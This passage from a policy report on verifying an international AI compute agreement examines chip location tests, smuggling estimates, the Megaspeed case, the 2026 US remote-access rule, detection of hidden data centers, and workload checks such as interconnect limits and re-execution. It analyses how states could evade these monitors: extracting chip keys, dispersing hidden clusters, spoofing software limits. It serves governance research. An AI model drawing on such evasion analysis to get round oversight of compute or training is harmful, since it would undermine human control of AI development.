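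An owner can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer proves that the chip is close. A slow answer, such as one that takes 30 milliseconds, proves very little, because the chip might be in southern China or in Johor behind a busy network connection. Cables also take indirect routes, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum that the delay allows. The sensible response to a slow answer is to repeat the test and then send someone to check.

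The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server there would need an answer in under two milliseconds to rule China out. The method also can't distinguish a declared data center from a warehouse across town, because each millisecond of response time corresponds to 100 kilometers. That might be precise enough for export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in, but consolidation requires knowing the building. Inspectors could put their own server inside each monitored facility, but at such short distances the time the chip takes to compute its signature would matter more than the time the signal takes to travel.

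The test locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself. If someone extracted the key and put it in another device in Johor, the answers would keep coming from Johor while the chip worked somewhere else. Extracting a key from a well-designed chip is difficult, but a state with a good laboratory might manage it, and a treaty would have to account for such a state.

Physical inspection avoids these problems because an inspector can see the rack, read the markings and connect test equipment directly to the server. But a visit covers one building on one day, costs far more than a signal test, and needs the host country's permission. Signal tests can run every hour on every chip that supports them. The two methods would work best together, with inspectors confirming that the chips are in the declared building and signal tests alerting them if chips stop responding between visits.

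### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that have reached China in breach of American controls. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer it from scattered evidence, including press reports of individual deals.

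The Financial Times concluded in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, that would be about 32,000 chips. The true number was probably smaller, because newer chips cost more and smugglers charge extra. Because the $1 billion figure is a minimum and covers only three months, it is consistent with the other estimate but doesn't narrow it much.

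Criminal cases give another partial view of chip smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The charges do not establish guilt, and the total includes only what investigators found, which could be a small or large part of the trade.

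Even the lowest of these numbers, ten thousand chips, would be serious under a strict treaty, because it would fill 625 clusters of 16. But export controls are easier to evade than a treaty would be, because the country that receives the chips has no duty to stop the smuggling. If China were a member, Chinese companies would have to register every chip they bought, and foreign inspectors could visit those companies. The worry would then shift from smugglers acting alone to governments that helped them.

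### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. It has reportedly bought more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, in hardware worth between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

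Some of this hardware allegedly ended up in China. American officials began investigating in 2024, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's government has confirmed that it looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have continued elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

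So far no authority has publicly established that a diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the American agencies announced no charges against it in their November statement. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Listed companies need a license to buy American technology and can expect to be refused one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or could become involved in diverting chips, but as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, it did not say in the rule that they had diverted any.

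One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese internet company Alibaba, which rented chips from Megaspeed. Alibaba calls the listing an error and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. It is unclear what findings led the department to list Apex, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*.

A chip registry would have made the investigation much simpler. Officials had to reconstruct the company's purchases from its supplier's sales records and then visit in person. With a registry, they could have had a list of every chip, checked whether each one responded from its declared location, and searched for those that didn't. If the chips were still in Malaysia, these checks would have cleared the company of smuggling within days.

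But it would have revealed nothing wrong with the rentals, because Alibaba could have used thousands of chips remotely from China while they all stayed at their registered locations.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Renting chips over the internet, known as remote access, became very common across Asia after the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. The American government allowed it for years because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had advised that selling computing capacity wasn't an export if the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't get around the sales ban by buying through a foreign subsidiary. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that such subsidiaries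 need a license wherever they are, which BIS guidance confirmed on May 31, 2026. But the same subsidiary could rent from a Malaysian company that had bought its chips legally.

BIS released a rule against this on November 16, 2026. The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the publication to November 19. Tang incorrectly reported that the rule took effect immediately.

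The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or about two dozen other places, including Russia and Iran. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that is 1,979 times 8, so the threshold is equal to

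$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ H100s.}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the usual round figure of 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the figure at about 330 of Nvidia's faster, more advanced chips.

The threshold covers a single data center or several linked ones that operate as one pool. Data center operators have three main duties under the rule:

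- They have to tell their suppliers what checks they make on customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If an operator can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.
- They need a license before they start providing computing power above the threshold to a restricted company, even on chips installed earlier.
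- If they were already doing so, they have 90 days from publication to get a license, which means until February 17, 2027.

The rule makes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exception by giving the operators of these systems 90 days before they need a license.

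The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement. Companies headquartered in the United States can send chips to their own data centers in the five countries without a license, but the exporter must send BIS a monthly report of every transaction. The report must include the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

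That is close to a registry entry, but the list has no serial numbers. BIS could learn that 5,000 chips of a certain type went to Johor in March, and an inspector could later count 5,000 chips of that type there but could not tell whether they were the same ones. A company with several shipments could show inspectors the same chips for two of them.

The threshold would also be far too high for a treaty. Running at half their 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would reach the training ceiling in MIRI's draft, $10^{24}$ FLOP, in about a month. A company could apparently also avoid triggering the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators and running a separate job on each group. The American government had a different aim, to keep Chinese companies from training models near the frontier, and a few hundred chips matter little for that.

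The rule might not survive a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to cloud services, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. It is too early to judge the rule's results because operators with existing Chinese customers still have until February to apply.

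Some governments in the region have also begun to act. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. If Malaysia follows through, investigators could compare its figures with the American records.

### Tracking by Nvidia and by law

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their location. Reuters reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, the method described above. Nvidia presented the software as optional, but now calls it Fleet Intelligence and requires cloud providers to use it.

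A manufacturer can impose such a condition much faster than a legislature, and it already has a relationship with every large buyer. Its main penalty is to stop selling to a buyer, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed 17 months before the Commerce Department acted. However, a reseller who plans to divert chips has little reason to install the software on them. The arrangement also depends on the manufacturer to report its customers, even though it earns money from every sale and would lose customers by reporting them.

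As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. In mid-November 2026, Tang still listed chip tracking among the proposals before the Senate, so Congress had not made it law, either separately or through the annual defense authorization bill.

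The government already sets conditions on chips sold to China itself, without a new act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), its January rule on H200 sales, requires Chinese buyers to carry out screening that also covers remote access by their own customers. BIS would find it hard to check whether they do this.

### Objections to chips that reveal their location

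The most common technical objection is that a tracking feature creates a security hole. Every chip of a given model would have the same feature, so a single flaw would affect hundreds of thousands of chips. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that building in hidden access or a way to shut chips down would be a gift to hackers. Supporters reply that a location check only requires the chip to sign a random number, which recent Nvidia chips can already do, and that outside experts could examine the code. This is a good answer for a location check alone, but a weaker one for software that also collects data on how the chips are running.

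A registry poses a smaller privacy problem than monitoring what chips compute. But a competitor or a foreign army with access to the records could still learn how much computing power an organization has and where it is, so access would need strict limits.

Companies also fear losing customers. The November rule adds paperwork even for data centers in allied countries, and it hurts some firms for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized", so fabs need a license to transfer those designers' advanced chips unless BIS has already approved the designer. Buyers who dislike these rules could switch to Huawei. That is a strong argument against tracking by one country, but an international system would apply the same rules to Huawei's chips, so buyers would have no untracked alternative.

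The fear of a remote off switch has already affected trade. In July 2025, soon after American lawmakers proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In principle, a chip can prove its location without anyone being able to disable it, but the buyer has to trust the manufacturer about this, and a later software update could add a way to shut the chip down. A Chinese ministry is unlikely to accept an American company's assurances. Jointly inspecting the chip's design and each update would help, but it would expose trade secrets. Some supporters of an international agreement want a shutdown feature to penalize violations, which makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

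### Records that a rival state can trust

The monthly reports to BIS go only to American officials, so China couldn't use them to check whether the United States was keeping its side of an agreement. They also cover only exports, so they leave out every chip that an American company installs at home, as well as Huawei's chips in China.

Enforcement has also depended on politics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A government may have good reasons to delay, but a treaty partner couldn't rely on a registry whose owner decides case by case whether to act on it.

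An international registry would therefore have to let each side check the other's entries. Inspectors from both countries could be present at the packaging plants when chips get their identities, and both countries could run servers for the location tests. Each government could keep a full copy of the registry, with entries linked cryptographically so that neither could alter an old one unnoticed.

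A state that refused to show its rival where all its chips were could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of chip locations. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the list, but if the state later changed the list, the two would no longer match. Inspectors could then choose a few entries to see and visit those sites. This would protect some secrets between inspections, though a military would still have to disclose whichever entries the inspectors chose.

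The International Atomic Energy Agency's method of accounting for nuclear material would work well for chips. For any facility and period,

$$\text{expected stock} = \text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{shipped} - \text{destroyed}.$$

A data center that started with 50,000 chips, received 12,000, shipped out 3,000 and destroyed 1,000 should have 58,000. If inspectors find 57,900, then 100 are missing, enough for six clusters of 16. Nuclear inspectors have to accept small discrepancies because nobody can measure every gram of material in a processing plant, but chips can be counted exactly, so the difference should be zero.

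The calculation is only as accurate as the initial count of chips, and states themselves would supply that count for the millions of chips sold before any registry existed.

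## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

A state could hide chips by leaving them off its first declaration, and the other members would have to find them largely without its help. Even if monitors tracked every new chip, the search would have to cover all chips shipped before the agreement began.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of catching a violation by whose cooperation they need. A government can use five of them without asking the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and need that state's permission. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports from the chips, depend on rules about how manufacturers design chips. Chips sold before an agreement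 would mostly lack such features, so a search for old chips would rely on the other eight methods.

### How many chips outsiders can already trace

Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI to estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

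In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock. That implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents, close to the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten give. The similarity suggests that their figure also counts H100-equivalents, although they call them chips.

Finding out who owns a chip is much easier than finding out which building it is in. Epoch AI had found facilities holding only about 15% of the total, or roughly three million chips. It looked for large sites in public sources and confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI's researchers that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the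 many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Governments could find far more than 15%, because they can demand records that a research institute can't.

An American inspector in China would find the search harder than the 78% figure suggests. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the US government can ask them where it is. The chips attributed to China are among those that Epoch AI could not trace to a company.

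China's total AI compute is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways to estimate it. Analysts can add up the chips that China has acquired through every channel, or work backward from the compute needed to train and run Chinese models. A monitor could compare both results with China's declaration. If the supply estimate were much higher than the declaration, China would probably have left out some chips. The second method wouldn't detect a secret project that never released a model.

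### Sales, customs and financial records

Trade records can reveal chips when they are bought or shipped. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in imports that the declared data centers in a region can't explain. Exporting countries already hold much of this data, so they can use it without the importing state's consent. Banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. In the early 2010s, one bank's report of suspicious activity led American investigators to an international bribery scheme, and more than $100 million was seized.

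These methods miss chips that never cross a border. If a Chinese ministry buys from Huawei, no foreign customs office records the sale, and the ministry's bank is unlikely to report it. Outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about 600,000 chips. Shell companies can also hide the real buyer, and an old sales record won't show where a chip went if its first owner resold it. To find that out, somebody has to visit the buyer, which usually requires consent.

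The research group C4ADS (2026) used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at the 2025 price. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled in total. The shipments C4ADS found come to less than a thousandth of the median estimate. C4ADS wasn't trying to count every chip, but trade records seem much more useful for proving particular diversions than for showing that no other chips are missing.

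### Cooling equipment and heat

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment that is hard to overlook from above. Satellites can photograph it without the suspected state's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this visible difference disappears as a facility gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
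|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The largest facility in the table fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of cooling towers next to a small building is suspicious. The smallest facility fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

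Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts. Their direct evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had only these four small sites and none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be lower. The economics of cooling provide some independent support, because cooling towers only pay for themselves above 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

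A limit of 10 megawatts will also correspond to more compute as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data center in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts for the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a site of 10 megawatts would hold

$$10 \times \frac{199{,}000}{237} \approx 8{,}400 \quad\text{now, and}\quad 10 \times \frac{904{,}000}{395} \approx 23{,}000 \quad\text{in 2028.}$$

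The second number is probably too low for a site with only new chips, because the Omaha average includes older ones. If satellites can't reliably find sites below 10 megawatts, the largest one they might miss will contain nearly three times as much compute within two years.

Infrared images can help show whether the equipment is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt data center building with a reported startup date of October 2025. Its cooling units were already on the roof, but a drone's thermal camera showed that they were uniformly cold, so the building wasn't yet operating. This test would miss chips that a state kept switched off in storage. The drone also had to fly close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can refuse access to its airspace, which makes drones and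 aircraft least useful against the governments best able to hide a large facility.

All this applies to owners who aren't trying to hide their data centers. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could conceal both a site's building and its heat. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that active concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

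### Electricity use

A data center draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with electricity records could look for that pattern and roughly estimate how many chips a site contains. Economists have similarly questioned China's reported growth by comparing it with the country's energy use.

Wasil and colleagues class energy monitoring as something a government can do alone, though it may have to obtain grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten say this monitoring needs the cooperation of electric utilities, which usually means the state must cooperate too. A site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

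Many innocent buildings also run continuously, including cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Power data alone wouldn't distinguish one of these sites from an AI data center, so someone would have to look inside.

Inspectors could plausibly visit every large data center. A 2023 estimate puts the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, with 70% confidence, although it probably misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers are above 0.1 megawatts, and inspecting all of them at 100 visits a week would take two to six years. Those inspections would still miss a hidden site that isn't on a list of data centers. Power use might not reveal a small one either,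 because 0.1 megawatts is an ordinary load for a mid-size business, and there are millions of those.

### People who know about a hidden site

A whistleblower can reveal a site that produces no suspicious image or record. Engineers, electricians, delivery drivers and neighbors might notice something. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards, anonymous reporting channels and legal protection, using the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program as a model. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people shared $83 million after exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million.

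Whistleblowing is harder when the hidden project belongs to a government. The Merrill Lynch informants could rely on American courts to protect them and punish their employer, but someone reporting a secret military data center would be informing on the state that runs the courts. Other countries could offer asylum as well as money, but the whistleblower would still have to reach them. Those countries don't need the state's consent to receive a report, although the state can do a lot to prevent one.

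Regular interviews would partly solve this problem. If inspectors had the right to speak privately with AI researchers and data center staff, an informant wouldn't have to approach them first, and would be somewhat harder to identify because colleagues would be interviewed too. Inspectors could also ask why several experienced chip engineers had left their jobs and where they were working now. Interviews need the state's permission, however, and a government could coach the people it sent. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without permission, but nobody outside them knows how often they would succeed.

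Smaller projects are again the hardest to find. They have fewer employees and contractors, so there are fewer potential informants. At a site with 16 chips, only one or two people might need to understand its purpose.

### The enforcement breaking point

The compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working its enforcement breaking point. For satellite images, this is around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

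Published proposals already set thresholds below that. MIRI's draft requires monitoring from 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Andrea Miotti and co-authors' *A Narrow Path* starts regulation at $10^{17}$ FLOP per second and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* at $10^{18}$, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. All three proposals would therefore regulate facilities that satellites can't reliably distinguish from ordinary buildings. The last two also set absolute limits of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, which satellites could help enforce if the owner wasn't hiding the facility.

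Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold falls, detection of hidden facilities fails before the tracking of new chips or the supervision of declared ones. Those two tasks deal with chips that monitors already know about. Monitors can track each chip separately at any threshold, and they can cut a declared facility's power if they can't tell what it is doing. Supervising more facilities would cost more, but the methods would still work. Hidden facilities become harder to find at lower thresholds because each one leaves fewer traces and there are more ordinary buildings it could be.

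This ranking is convincing about which task gets harder fastest, but it doesn't prove that the other two are solved. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the controls successfully, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also don't recommend putting most research money into detection, since progress on the other tasks may be easier.

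They also estimate that a hidden stock could hold at most roughly one million chips, because investigators could probably trace the rest of the 4.5 million that have no known owner. The stock could be larger if a traced owner had secretly moved its chips, or if a government helped a known company falsify its records.

### Plan A's estimate that governments could find 98.5%

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would first identify the giant data centers that hold most of them, then trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

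The project's underlying forecast, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is about a deliberate Chinese attempt to hide chips. The project forecasts with 80% confidence that if China began competently diverting chips one year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". If the forecast is right, 98.5% is a cautious figure, because the remaining 1.5% is just above that range.

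The forecast assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China has only a year to prepare. A government that expected a treaty could start earlier. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, is already twice the remainder. Not all of those chips would stay hidden, because China might declare them and investigators know who bought some of them. But a state that wanted a secret stock would probably start with chips whose paper trail was already broken. However, the forecast counts chips as hidden unless the evidence is unambiguous, so American intelligence might have good leads on some of them.

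Alexander writes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in monitored sites, but the forecast refers to the world's compute. The difference matters because the United States could know where 98.5% of the world's chips were and still be unable to find a large share of China's. Today 1.4% of the world's stock would be about 280,000 chips, or a quarter of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China.

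Applied to today's stock, the remainder is

$$0.015 \times 20.2 \text{ million} \approx 300{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

Those 300,000 chips would fill about 30 sites of 10,000 or almost 19,000 clusters of 16. If a state could link them all efficiently, they could repeat one of the largest training runs of late 2025 in about 39 days, running at half their 16-bit speed. A single site of 10,000 would take about three years to do the same run, but would reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft in just over two days.

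Spreading the chips out has advantages and disadvantages for the state hiding them. Suppose that inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering each of the 30 sites, and that finding one doesn't help them find another. The chance that they find at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

The state would probably get caught, but on average it would lose only three of its 30 sites unless the first discovery led inspectors to others. If it used 19,000 small clusters instead, inspectors would almost certainly find some, but it would lose only 16 chips each time.

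The scenario's chip stock is much larger than today's because the deal comes later. One of its authors put the total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so a remainder of 1.5% would be three million. The project's median estimate for a secret program was 1.5 million, before accounting for possible detection.

### Why a small hidden stock might take over a decade

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret program would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and to gain a decisive advantage. It reasons mainly that progress depends on compute, and the monitored companies would have far more of it. In its scenario, the secret program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while around half of the world's 200 million are used for AI research and development. The monitored companies would therefore have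 about 200 times as much research compute, and the secret program would need nearly 17 years to match a month of their computation.

The ratio is sensitive to how much compute stays hidden. With the project's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same month of work would take between five and six years. This simple calculation leaves out algorithmic improvements, which could shorten both times.

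Those improvements could also spread from the open effort to the secret one. That is one reason Plan A relies mainly on additional chips, which a hidden program can't copy. But Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because governments or companies could quickly redirect them to building more capable AI if the agreement collapsed.

The ten-year estimate would also be wrong if someone found a way to train very capable AI with far less compute. One reader of the plan compares 1.5 million H100-equivalents with a common estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second. By that measure, the secret program could run the equivalent of at least 1.5 million brains. Nobody knows how to write software that uses chips as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the hardware would be too small. A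 reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* notes that there have been few sudden improvements that work with much less compute than the leading models use. That record is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it gives little assurance when a government would be looking for such an improvement for ten years.

The authors expect better lie detectors and monitoring tools to make them very confident by 2040 that no secret program exists. They think other countries would very likely discover a program of this size even without such tools, but they are less sure of that. Team members had different intuitions about secret programs, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

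The risk from a secret AI program might depend most on when the agreement starts. One Plan A author thinks the risk looks manageable if the agreement starts a year before AI can fully automate coding, as it does in the scenario, and more so if it starts earlier. The author is much more worried about an agreement that starts after that point, because a secret program would then begin with AI systems that could already do much of its research.

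## Checking what monitored chips are used for

Once chips are in a monitored facility, inspectors still need to check what the chips have computed, which is called workload verification. This is difficult because the inspectors work for a rival, and the facility also holds model weights that were expensive to produce, the private questions of millions of users and possibly military secrets. Without learning any of this information, the inspectors have to confirm that no forbidden training took place.

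Inspectors can miss a violation, such as a forbidden training run, or raise a false alarm when nobody cheated, perhaps because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, explains why false alarms are dangerous too. If inspectors treat every glitch as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they get used to dismissing glitches, a cheating state can pass off a violation as one.

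Cankaya assumes that both sides are states with the best hackers in the world, but neither wants to get caught. This makes the inspectors' job easier, because a state that cheats has to stay hidden every time. Inspectors can miss many violations and still deter a state, as long as its chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain.

### Cameras, seals and guards

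The other methods depend on physical security, even though a camera can't see what a chip computes. If someone can swap a power meter or run an extra cable out of a server, the measurements can't be trusted. Cankaya would have inspectors continuously monitor who enters the building, which machines they touch, the cabling of the monitoring devices and the outer perimeter. Sensors would also check for radio or sound signals that could carry data without using the cables. These sensors would send the inspectors only an alarm.

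Tamper-evident seals on the equipment would show if anyone had opened it, and inspectors would examine a random selection of the seals. Cankaya treats seals as a useful extra because a capable state might learn to defeat them by practicing in secret on copies, so guards or cameras would still have to watch the equipment.

### What power use reveals

A power meter gives a rough estimate of how much a server has computed. Inspectors could add up the work the owner declares and compare it with the total the power readings imply.

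Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10% error for such estimates on H100s. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000 chips, far more than are needed to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft. Power readings could therefore expose large false claims about chip use but could not enforce a low ceiling.

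Other readings can help identify the type of work. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a Claude model used a machine's power, temperature, memory use and clock speed to estimate whether it was training or running a model, and how large that model was. It is still unclear how well such AI inspectors would work if the machine's owner tried to deceive them.

### Limiting the links between chips

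The traffic between chips helps show whether they are being used for training or inference. In large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data and exchange their proposed weight changes, called gradients, at every step. During inference, when the copies only answer users, they don't need to communicate with one another. A regime could therefore cap the speed of the links between groups of chips, which would greatly slow training but leave inference almost unaffected.

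*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much bandwidth DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, needs for training and for answering users. Its gradients take up about 1.3 terabytes, so sending and receiving them every 10 seconds during training requires about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips that answers users needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, because text is compact. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, sending the gradients once would take more than two weeks.

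Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on four Nvidia A100s in two servers:

- Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers.
- Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second.
- Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes.
- Training with DiLoCo, a method that exchanges updates rarely, cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. It still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitor detected.

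The gap is wide enough that it would probably persist on better hardware, though four chips and small models are weak evidence about a frontier data center. The test provides little evidence about enforcement because the monitoring software ran on the machines it was supposed to check. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" for that reason. They report that Amodo Design, a hardware company, was simultaneously prototyping limits that run on separate networking processors.

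The limit also doesn't affect training within a group of chips that share fast links. One such group of 72 H100s, running at half their 16-bit speed, could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in under 11 months, but would need about 440 years to repeat one of the largest runs of late 2025. Link limits therefore suit an agreement meant to prevent frontier-scale training better than one with a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

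Even a facility that follows the rules would sometimes exceed the limit, because loading a model onto the chips involves far more data than running it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the weights through a server that the inspectors trust to check them first.

### Functions built into the chip

Some AI chips can provide evidence about what they run. Secure boot keeps a chip from starting with unapproved system software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area that shields a program even from the owner of the machine. The chip can sign a statement about which program and model ran there, so an inspector can confirm the model's identity without seeing its weights.

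*Beyond Training* (2026) rates this kind of check as near-term. The hardware it needs is already in commercial use, and providers could have the check in place within two to three years if a regulator required it. But Google's and Amazon's AI services don't yet let customers request it, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature.

That estimate of two to three years assumes that the regulator trusts the manufacturer. A signature from an Nvidia chip would convince a Chinese inspector only if he believed that Nvidia had kept its keys secret from the American government. An American inspector would have the same doubt about Huawei. Taking the chip apart might not resolve these doubts. Cankaya cites research in which altering the chemical treatment of the silicon sabotaged a chip without adding any circuitry, a change that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal.

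### Repeating randomly chosen work

In re-execution, inspectors have a sample of the declared work repeated on computers they trust and compare the results. Under Cankaya's design, this would work as follows:

1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, computes a hash (a cryptographic fingerprint) of the data that enters or leaves a group of chips.
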